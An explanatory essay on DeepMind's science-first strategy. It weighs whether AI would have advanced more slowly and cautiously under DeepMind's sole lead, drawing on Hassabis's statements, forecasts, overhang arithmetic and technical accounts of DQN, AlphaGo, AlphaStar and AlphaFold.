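# DeepMind's science-first strategy and whether AI would have advanced more slowly under its lead

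## What does it mean to say that a DeepMind-led field would have been slower?

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Hassabis later recalled in a note to staff that many people at the time thought of general AI as science fiction (Google DeepMind, 2023). Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written his thesis on machine superintelligence and helped spread the term AGI. Suleyman had left Oxford without a degree and set up a helpline for young Muslims.

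The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* reports a talk to students and alumni in which Hassabis described the founders' plan as two steps: solve artificial intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. DeepMind's researchers began with games, where a program can play millions of rounds and every round ends in a result. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. According to Google DeepMind's own history, an early program called DQN learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion of the board game Go. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins so well that the organisers of the field's regular contest declared a fifty-year-old problem solved. DeepMind's science-first strategy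 is this practice of testing methods on games and then on scientific problems, before or instead of building consumer products.

DeepMind was expensive to run and had no product for years. The investor Peter Thiel put in about $2 million for half of the company, and his partners later declined to keep investing. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, gives this account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In early 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google for roughly $650 million. Their conditions included an ethics board, and they later spent years negotiating for independence.

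DeepMind gained a rival on 11 December 2015, when OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015). Its funders had committed $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Elon Musk, who had offered to buy DeepMind but was turned down by Hassabis, co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to direct its research. According to Mallaby, DeepMind's staff were well ahead and stayed fairly relaxed until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

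The following April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group. Brain researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026).

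### The claim

Some people think this history shows a better path that the field missed. They claim that if nobody had founded OpenAI in December 2015 and DeepMind had become the field's single leader, AGI would have arrived later than it actually will, and its makers would have handled it with more care. A single leader is a developer so far ahead that no rival's progress forces its pace. The claim is a counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. Nobody can run the experiment, so the case has to rest on what DeepMind's people actually did and wanted.

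The answer depends heavily on which event the counterfactual removes. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a much larger change, in which nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction and people first learned about language models in 2025. It treats both DeepMind and OpenAI as having accelerated progress. That is compatible with the claim here, because DeepMind may have sped up the field compared with a world without AGI laboratories and still have been slower alone than in a race with OpenAI. A narrower change would cancel only the launch of ChatGPT and leave OpenAI with its staff, money and models. Removing OpenAI itself would leave Google Brain in place, probably keep Sutskever at Google, and leave Musk with his fortune and his grievance.

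Whether AGI would have arrived later under DeepMind's lead is hard to measure, because the field has not agreed that it has arrived at all. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he felt it was close. Altman had gone further the month before, telling a podcast that the singularity was already under way, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The comparison is therefore between two expected dates for AGI, one in the actual world and one in a world led by DeepMind. An earlier milestone, such as the year the public gets a capable chatbot, is an unreliable substitute because it can be delayed without delaying AGI. If the falling price of computing power mostly sets the date of AGI, a world without OpenAI might see chatbots years later and AGI at about the same time. If new ideas and expensive bets on old ones set the date, removing a company that made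 such bets delays AGI as well.

### Slower and more cautious are separate claims

"Slower" means AGI arrives later. "More cautious" means developers test more, release later or limit what people may do with a system. The two often go together, since testing takes time, but either can happen without the other.

Google was slow but not careful with Bard, the chatbot that was its first public answer to ChatGPT. Bard came out about three months after ChatGPT and was unreliable. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* on the blog Millicosm calls the launch both too slow and too fast. Delays can also go unexplained. In August 2026, eNCA reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had apparently missed its planned June launch, but gave no reason. Extra safety testing could cause such a delay, but so could a disappointing training run or the loss of senior staff, and the same article lists several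 departures.

The opposite combination is a laboratory that trains each model as fast as its chips allow, then tests it for six months and opens it only to selected users. It reaches AGI no later, but the public gets access later. Google's leaders promised both speed and care when they announced the 2023 merger. Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told staff that the new unit would reach the benefits of general AI faster, and that building it safely called for greater speed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote on Google's blog that the merger would significantly accelerate progress and also make systems safer. These were promises made under pressure from ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what Hassabis would have chosen without a rival. They do show that he did not equate safety with delay, at least in public.

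### Four conditions

To get from DeepMind's record to a path that was slower and more careful by choice, four things have to hold at once:

- DeepMind would have stayed ahead.
- Its leaders would have wanted to go slowly.
- They would have had the power to act on that wish inside Google.
- No other developer would have forced their pace.

DeepMind's lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present level, could shrink even though it seemed comfortable in 2015. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's history, says that DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much scale would improve AI models, and fell behind for a while as a result. Without OpenAI to exploit the mistake, perhaps nobody would have overtaken DeepMind. Or Google Brain might have, which would have kept the lead inside the same company but given it to a different team.

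Hassabis has said that he wanted a slower path. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton", a single project without competitors, offered the best chance of safe AI. But having a single project would determine who builds AGI and affect the speed only indirectly. Hassabis liked to compare DeepMind with the Manhattan Project, which gathered the best physicists in one place and worked at a frantic pace, largely for fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

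Hassabis's wish to go slower would also have mattered little if he could not act on it. Pichai decided on the 2023 merger, and Google funded DeepMind's research, at nearly a billion dollars a year by Mallaby's estimate. Hassabis's power to refuse an instruction to hurry would have depended on what he had won in the sale conditions and the independence talks.

The absence of a rival is the easiest of the four conditions to break. The LessWrong review reports that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If that is right, suspicion of a competing product was enough to bring a release forward. In remarks published by Fortune (2026), Hassabis said DeepMind was now only one actor alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He was describing a world that includes OpenAI, and some of those developers owe their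 start to its example or its former staff, but others might have appeared anyway. One of them close behind DeepMind would have been enough to break the condition.

### Three readings of a slow-looking act

Much of the evidence about DeepMind's intentions consists of decisions that look slow, such as spending years on games and turning late to language models. Hassabis and his colleagues may have seen a faster route and rejected it as too dangerous. They may instead have bet on the route they thought was technically best, and it turned out to be slow. Or someone outside DeepMind may have forced the decision on them, such as investors who would not pay or a parent company with other plans.

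DeepMind's early work on games may have had three causes. A preference for caution fits, because a learning system that can act only inside an Atari game can do no harm. Hassabis said in Cambridge that games were the "perfect proving ground" for AI and that he moved on to science once the techniques were mature, which sounds like a bet on a method. An outside constraint also fits, because a company with $2 million in the bank could not have afforded much else.

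The readings lead to different predictions for a world without OpenAI. A preference for caution would remain, and might grow stronger without a rival to fear. A constraint would remain only if its source did, and Google would still have owned DeepMind. If DeepMind had made a mistaken bet, it might have stuck with it for longer, because it was OpenAI's success that exposed the mistake. The field would then have moved more slowly without anyone choosing to slow down.

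### Weighing the evidence

It is not enough that an act fits a reading. Evidence favours caution over a technical bet only if that evidence was likelier to turn up given caution than given the bet. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | caution) ÷ P(evidence | bet)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. DeepMind's talk of building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity probably has a ratio close to 1, because a laboratory would be likely to say such things whatever its real reasons for moving slowly. Mallaby remarks that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity, and OpenAI's founding announcement also warned of the damage that human-level AI could do.

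An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Someone with no opinion starts by giving each reading a one-in-three chance. They then learn that a laboratory spent its early years on games. Later they find a memo in which the laboratory's head orders staff not to release a finished, saleable system until they have tested it further.

| Reading | At the start | Chance of years on games under this reading | After the games | Chance of the memo under this reading | After the memo |
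|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for caution | 33% | 60% | 37.5% | 30% | 86% |
| Technical bet | 33% | 80% | 50% | 3% | 11% |
| Outside constraint | 33% | 20% | 12.5% | 3% | 3% |

The years on games were quite likely under caution, but more likely under the bet. The ratio of caution to bet is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, which shifts the odds slightly towards the bet. Caution still gains a little overall, because the games were three times as likely under caution as under constraint. Nearly all the evidence for caution comes from the memo, which is ten times as likely under caution as under either alternative. Together the two items turn even odds between caution and bet into 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 to 1 in favour of caution.

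Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only when the items are independent of each other under each reading. Much of the published material on DeepMind is not independent. The LessWrong review, the Millicosm review and Mallaby's talk count as one item because they all draw on the same book, whose author spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and did not interview Altman.

The probabilities of the four conditions also multiply. If each has a 60% chance, again an invented figure, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. Someone can therefore think each condition more likely than not and still have good reason to doubt the whole claim.

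The conditions are probably linked, because a laboratory far in front has more leverage over its parent company and less reason to worry about competitors. If the chances of having the power to go slowly and of facing no serious rival each rise to 80% once the other two conditions hold, the product becomes about 23%. A sceptic can make almost any thesis look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and treating them as independent.

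The multiplication also covers only the case in which DeepMind chose to go slowly. AGI might also have come later because the single leader had backed a slow method and no competitor had demonstrated a faster one. That would require a lasting lead and the absence of rivals, but no wish to go slowly and no power to resist Google. This kind of delay would not by itself bring greater care, because a laboratory can use a slow method for years and test its systems no more than anyone else.

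## What slower path does Demis Hassabis say he wanted?

Since ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis has said several times that he wanted AI to develop more slowly. In 2026 he began to specify how much more slowly, by ten or even twenty years. If he already felt this way when DeepMind was ahead, he at least wanted to lead the field at a slower pace. But he made nearly all of these statements after DeepMind had lost its lead, so the timing of each one and what he stood to gain from it matter.

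### Statements since ChatGPT

Six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (*DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, 12 January 2023). The phrase reverses an old Facebook motto about releasing products first and fixing them later. He compared some AI developers to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. He objected to how companies released their systems, but did not say that AGI itself should come later.

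He said much the same in public over the next two years. In March 2023 he told Axios (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*) that developers should be "bold and responsible" and should use the scientific method to understand a system before releasing it. In a 2024 Fortune op-ed, he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, looked forward to AI speeding up scientific discovery. They expected people to solve the technical and ethical problems, given enough time and care.

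He went further in an August 2025 interview with the Guardian. According to Crouse's *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (2025), he said he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it on problems such as curing cancer. He also said that other leading laboratories had systems about as capable as ChatGPT before OpenAI launched it, but held them back because of faults such as hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. In his account, nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how useful people would find such a system despite its faults. Hassabis concluded that developers can be too close to their own technology. His explanation sounds more like a misjudgment about a product than a decision to protect the public, and it is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter him.

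Hassabis described this path most fully in April 2026 on Cleo Abram's programme *Huge Conversations* (transcript at Versolexis), when she asked him about the Guardian remark. He said that ideally the best scientists would have worked together on the later stages of AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that governments fund jointly, and made sure they understood each step. This might have taken "a decade or even two decades longer", but he thought the extra time made sense for such an important technology.

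The public would have received some of the benefits before AGI arrived. While working carefully on AGI, developers would have used some of the same methods to build narrow AI systems such as AlphaFold, which each handle one kind of task. Hassabis imagined many such systems leading to cures for cancer, new materials and new sources of energy.

He described the same plan to an audience at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published that June. There he said that AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later" and did not mention twenty. Neither figure seems to come from a calculation, but he probably had in mind a delay of many years, much longer than a few months of extra testing.

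Hassabis said this plan failed largely because language turned out to be easier for machines than he had expected. He had thought they might need one, two or three more breakthroughs to handle language and abstract ideas, but transformers with some reinforcement learning were enough. That turned AI into a commercial technology that companies could improve by spending money. Without OpenAI, language would have been no harder for machines to learn, and Google already had the transformer. Companies might have discovered the market for chatbots later, but it would still have existed.

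A CERN for AI also differs from a field that DeepMind leads alone. Scientists from many institutions would have examined each other's work, and Google would have had to let outsiders into its most valuable research. Hassabis might have wanted that, but Google answered to shareholders, so it is much less clear that its executives would have agreed.

### The July 2026 proposal

In July 2026, Hassabis published a practical plan titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that people could deal with the technical risks of AI if they gave themselves "the time and space", but that they were not currently doing so. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the government oversees.

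The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored high enough on them as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

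Hassabis had spent months discussing his proposed watchdog with the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. The month before, the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

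The plan is far more modest than a CERN-style project that takes ten extra years. A 30-day review would delay each release but hardly delay AGI, since developers could still use the unreleased model in their own research. Only the coordinated slowdown could delay AGI much, and Hassabis did not say what test result would trigger one, how long it would last or what would happen to a laboratory that refused.

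Hassabis explained at Stanford why he was not asking Google to slow down by itself. He called the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit them all. A company that takes longer to make a system safer falls behind one that does not. Someone who believes this can race as hard as anybody and still sincerely wish that nobody had to. Google's pace since 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what Hassabis would have done without a rival.

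Hassabis would accept only limited delay from governments. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that laws passed in a hurry, before people understood the technology, would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation was worse than none. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported this in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

### Did he think so before ChatGPT?

The best evidence that Hassabis wanted a slower path is an interview he gave on DeepMind's own podcast in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He told the presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, that as developers came close to AGI, it might be best to pause the push for better performance. Researchers could then analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps even prove things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best minds to join in, compared the group to the Avengers, and had already raised the idea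 with the mathematician Terence Tao.

Hassabis had already described much of the 2026 plan in 2022, including a slow final stage, an effort to understand the systems before going on, and a gathering of leading scientists. He cannot have made up that part in response to ChatGPT. He gave the figure of ten or twenty years only later. He may have had a long delay in mind in 2022, but a pause to analyse a system could also last six months.

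Other evidence goes back further but depends on memory. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the visit to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis wanted to understand AI's long-term effects on society before anyone invented the technology. Hassabis said at Stanford that ten or fifteen years earlier he had worried about a race. Both men were speaking after ChatGPT, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Still, Hassabis's worry fits Mallaby's report that he thought a single project offered the best chance of safe AI.

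Another reason to doubt Hassabis's account is that it could help his reputation. The head of a laboratory that has lost its lead looks better if he held back on principle than if he failed to see what was coming. But Hassabis has also said openly that he misjudged how hard language would be and how much people would like chatbots, and he probably would have left that out if he only wanted to protect his reputation.

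Commercial interest is harder to rule out as a motive. In January 2023 Google had no public rival to ChatGPT, so it stood to gain if its competitors took more care over their releases. Hassabis became more explicit about wanting a slower path in 2025 and 2026, even though Fortune describes a surge in Google's AI in 2025. This suggests that helping Google catch up was not his only motive. But a large company can also gain from a slowdown when it is doing well. Google can afford a testing regime more easily than a small competitor can, and a coordinated slowdown would tend to keep the leading companies ahead.

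DeepMind's decision to publish its Chinchilla research in early 2022 is a useful test of his words. The research showed that developers had trained many of the best language models inefficiently and explained how to get more ability out of the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publication would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies could use the method to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. He said DeepMind published it anyway partly because others also knew about the effect.

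A single leader would not have had that reason, so the episode fits the idea that rivals made DeepMind less careful. It also shows how little was needed to outweigh the worry. Nobody was forcing DeepMind to publish, and it would have lost little beyond scientific credit by holding the paper back.

The podcast remark raises the odds that Hassabis really prefers caution, perhaps by a factor of two or three, because a laboratory head who cared only about speed would have had little reason to suggest a pause. It should not raise them much further, because a promise to pause in some future year requires no sacrifice when it is made and concerns only the last stage of AI development.

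### A project due in 2030

DeepMind's founders did not expect AGI to take very long. Fortune (2025) reports that Legg's median forecast has for decades been 2028, meaning he sees a 50% chance of AGI arriving by then. On his blog at the end of 2011, he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. The average was later because he allowed some chance of a much longer wait.

In an April 2026 podcast interview, Hassabis recalled that Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and added, "I think we're pretty much on track" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). His own recent forecasts put AGI sooner. In the latest, from the October interview with the Wall Street Journal, he expects it within three years (also reported in Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

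| Date of forecast | Forecast for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (Legg, as Hassabis recalls it) | 20 years | about 2030 |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | a very good chance within five years | by 2031 |
| May 2026, at Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

In 2010, twenty years was a very ambitious figure, and Hassabis's other remarks also suggest that he did not plan to go slowly. He told the Stanford audience that the founders started DeepMind when they felt ready to make fast progress, and he told TIME that he went into AI because he thought it would be the fastest route to answers to the big questions in science.

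Legg was estimating when AGI would arrive, and he could have thought 2028 likely while wishing for 2050. But someone who expects AGI within 20 years and thinks a single careful project should build it has a reason to hurry even if OpenAI does not exist, because another group may get there first if he is slow.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's wish for an extra ten or twenty years. Counted from 2030, the CERN path would have brought AGI between 2040 and 2050. But the founders already expected AGI in about 2030 before there was any race with OpenAI. If the race had brought AGI forward by a decade or more, it should be arriving well before the date they first forecast, but it is arriving on the original schedule.

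One answer is that Legg's date was for when AGI would become possible, and the slow final stage would have taken additional time. DeepMind would have worked quickly until AGI was close, then stopped to study what it had built. This fits the 2022 podcast remark and Hassabis's 2026 statement that he wanted the careful approach for the later stages. On this reading, we can learn little about his wish to slow down from DeepMind's first decade, because the time to do so had not yet come.

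Or the original forecast may have been too optimistic for the methods DeepMind was using. The forecast date has barely changed, even though language turned out easier than Hassabis expected and companies then spent enormous sums on it. Without those two advantages, AGI might well have arrived years after 2030, and DeepMind would have missed its own schedule without having chosen to wait.

### What he likes about the faster path

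Hassabis sees some benefits in the way AI has actually developed. He told Abram that progress is faster, which helps every good use of AI. The public can use systems that are perhaps only three to six months behind those in the labs, so people learn what AI can and cannot do and society gets used to a huge change gradually. He thinks this is probably better than having no AGI one day and AGI the next. Millions of users also find faults that a company's own testers would miss, however good they are.

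These benefits are a problem for the CERN plan because most of them depend on releasing general systems early. Biologists' use of AlphaFold's protein database doesn't show how a chatbot might mislead a lonely teenager or help a criminal. A closed project could hire thousands of testers, but it could not easily reproduce millions of people using a system for their own purposes. After an extra decade, its scientists might understand the inner workings of their models much better than anyone does today but still know less about what happens when the public uses them.

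The narrow systems might also have delivered less than Hassabis hoped. AlphaFold has about three million users in 190 countries, but developing medicines takes much longer than predicting protein structures. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, was planning its first human trial for late 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. Hassabis complained at Stanford that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds by now. If general AI would cure diseases sooner, a delay of ten or twenty years would lead to many deaths, and narrow AI would prevent only some of them.

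### The overhang objection

Another argument against delay is that chips get cheaper while researchers wait. When they start again, they can train much larger models for the same money, so they may get through stages in a year or two that would otherwise have taken ten. People who work on AI policy call this unused capacity an overhang. A delay might therefore slow progress at first but make it more sudden later, leaving society less time to react.

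The size of the effect depends on how quickly chips improve. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, then after a delay of *t* years a dollar buys 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much. For graphics chips, the doubling time has been roughly two and a half years. At that rate, a ten-year delay allows four doublings, so a fixed budget buys 16 times as much computing, and a training run that costs $1 billion at the start costs $62.5 million at the end.

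Defenders of a slower path reply that chip prices depend partly on AI, because chipmakers design better AI chips and build more factories when AI companies buy so many chips. If AI had advanced more slowly, those companies would have spent less and chips would have improved more slowly, though demand from games, phones and ordinary data centres would still have paid for some progress. If the doubling time had been five years, the overhang after a decade would have been fourfold.

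| Doubling time | Length of delay | Computing for the same money | Cost of a $1 billion run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 10 years | 16 times | $62.5 million |
| 2.5 years | 20 years | 256 times | about $4 million |
| 5 years | 10 years | 4 times | $250 million |
| 5 years | 20 years | 16 times | $62.5 million |

The reply is a good one, but lower spending would leave room for a sudden jump. A company that has never spent more than $10 million on a model can decide to spend $1 billion, which buys 100 times as much computing even if prices don't fall. Companies in the actual race have already made much of that increase, but in a slower world it would still be possible, and a single impressive result could persuade investors to fund it. The main limit would be the supply of chips and electricity, because new factories and power stations take years to build.

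How abrupt the change would be also depends on why AI was delayed. The scientists in Hassabis's CERN would have kept working. They could have used cheaper chips as these appeared, trained a slightly larger model each year and studied it before going on, so progress inside the project need not have jumped suddenly. The public would still have seen a sudden jump if the project kept its general systems private. The project would also have had to prevent anyone else from competing for a decade or two while the cost of competing fell, perhaps from $1 billion to the price of a large office building.

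A delay that came from a mistake would have been worse in this respect. If DeepMind had led the field and failed to see what larger language models could do, nobody would have been studying them in the meantime. At the faster rate of improvement, an experiment that would have cost $5 million at the start would have cost about $310,000 ten years later, which many university departments could have paid. Whoever tried it first could have gone from a modest model to a very powerful one in a few steps, with none of the understanding that Hassabis wanted the extra years for.

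## Did work on games and proteins delay general AI or advance it?

DeepMind's years on games and proteins could explain why it might have reached AGI later than the actual field, but these two halves of its science-first strategy had different aims. Researchers used games to develop learning methods that they hoped would eventually work on anything, so the work on games was AGI research from the start. AlphaFold was narrow AI, which could benefit the public without bringing AGI much closer.

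### Learning Atari from the screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a neural network roughly what a human player gets: the picture on the screen, the score and a set of possible joystick moves. The network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated how many points each move would eventually bring. It improved these estimates with a rule called Q-learning:

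value of a move = points gained now + γ × value of the best next move

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so points in the distant future count for less. After each move, the program compared the two sides of the equation and adjusted the network to bring them closer. If a shot in Space Invaders scored, the network gradually assigned a higher value to the moment just before the shot, then to earlier and earlier moments in the game.

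Neural networks had often failed at this kind of learning, partly because each frame of a game looks almost the same as the last. DeepMind's researchers dealt with this by storing the most recent million frames and training on random samples from them. The agent began by moving at random, and after a million frames it still made one move in ten at random to keep exploring.

The researchers used the same design and settings for all seven games, though they trained a new network for each. The agent beat earlier learning programs on six games and an expert human player on three. This showed that one method could be used to learn quite different tasks without anyone explaining them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls going directly from pixels to joystick moves a major achievement. It adds that a few Atari games remained difficult, and that no system succeeded on 57 of the games until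 2020.

### From human Go games to self-play

A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every line of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described how AlphaGo narrowed the search:

1. A "policy network" studied 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen.
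2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a single position. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because a network trained on whole human games had simply memorised their results.
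4. During a match, AlphaGo used the networks to explore possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

At each branch of the search, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the move's average result in the search so far and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P* ÷ (1 + *N*). *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The program therefore began with moves a strong human might play, then tried others as the bonus for those first moves shrank. When the search ended, it played the move it had explored most.

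In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Experts had thought that a program was at least ten years away from beating a professional on a full-sized board. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cited its 37th move in the second game against Lee as an example of a creative new strategy. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlphaGo paper and was at OpenAI by the time it appeared.

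The next version did without human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network suggested moves and predicted the winner. Tree search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the researchers trained the network to imitate the results of its own search. A better network then made the next search stronger. Training reduced this quantity:

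*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first part measures the error between the actual result, *z*, and the predicted result, *v*. The second part shrinks as the network's move probabilities, *p*, get closer to those from the search, *π*. The last part discourages very large values of the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that program 100–0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. Human examples helped AlphaGo at first, but then seem to have limited how good it could become.

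*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, used almost identical settings for all three games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

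AlphaZero could easily play millions of practice games because a computer can simulate the rules exactly and determine who won. In his lecture, Hassabis lists similar conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. A scientist choosing a research question or a manager settling a dispute has no clear measure of success. AlphaZero was therefore general across board games but far from able to do the full range of intellectual work.

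### StarCraft and the return of human examples

In 2019 DeepMind tried something closer to ordinary life, the video game StarCraft II. Players see only part of the map, run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found that starting from random play no longer worked, because an agent was very unlikely to stumble on a sequence of thousands of actions that built an air force and used it well.

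DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing in a league against other agents. Simple self-play can cycle between strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the league included agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main ones. Training also penalised agents for straying too far from the choices of the imitation-trained version. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In a simplified experiment, agents trained without any human data had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method.

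By 2019, DeepMind was using many of the parts of a modern AI assistant to play StarCraft. Two years after AlphaGo Zero, it had gone back to human examples with AlphaStar, which first imitated people and then trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from their play. Developers later used much the same method to turn language models into chatbots. AlphaStar's network also contained a transformer, and when DeepMind (2019) announced the system, it expected the design to help with translation and language modelling.

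### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take biologists months or years. The version of AlphaFold that won the CASP14 contest in 2020 predicted a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described how it worked.

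The program starts by collecting similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A network of 48 blocks passes information back and forth between these sequences and a table of every pair of positions, with steps that make the distances geometrically consistent, since any three points have to form a possible triangle. Another part of the network then places each amino acid in space, and the program feeds its answer back in several times to refine it.

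AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments at that time covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later put predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. DeepMind consulted over 30 experts on biosecurity and ethics about the risks, according to Hassabis's slides.

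AlphaFold borrowed a good deal from general AI research. It used the attention mechanism found in transformers, and one of its training tasks, filling in hidden parts of a sequence, came from BERT, a Google language model. General AI research borrowed much less from AlphaFold, because the most original parts of its design concern evolution and the geometry of molecules. AlphaFold may have helped DeepMind indirectly by attracting good researchers and justifying its budget to Google, but that is hard to measure.

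AlphaFold's success also depended on unusually good data. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that it built on decades of experimental work. Biologists had put about 170,000 known protein structures in a public archive, and since 1994 they had run a blind contest to test predictions. Few fields have anything comparable, which may be one reason the 20 AlphaFolds that Hassabis hoped for do not yet exist. A slower path to AGI would have given other sciences more time to build such an archive, but they would still have had to build it.

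### How much did each project take?

DeepMind does not seem to have published how it divided its staff and computing power. Author lists are only a rough guide, since they don't show how long anyone spent on a project and leave out many engineers. The AlphaStar paper has 42 authors and the AlphaFold paper has 34. Only Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, David Silver and Oriol Vinyals, all senior figures, appear on both. AlphaFold therefore seems to have had a largely separate team, although its members might otherwise have worked on general AI.

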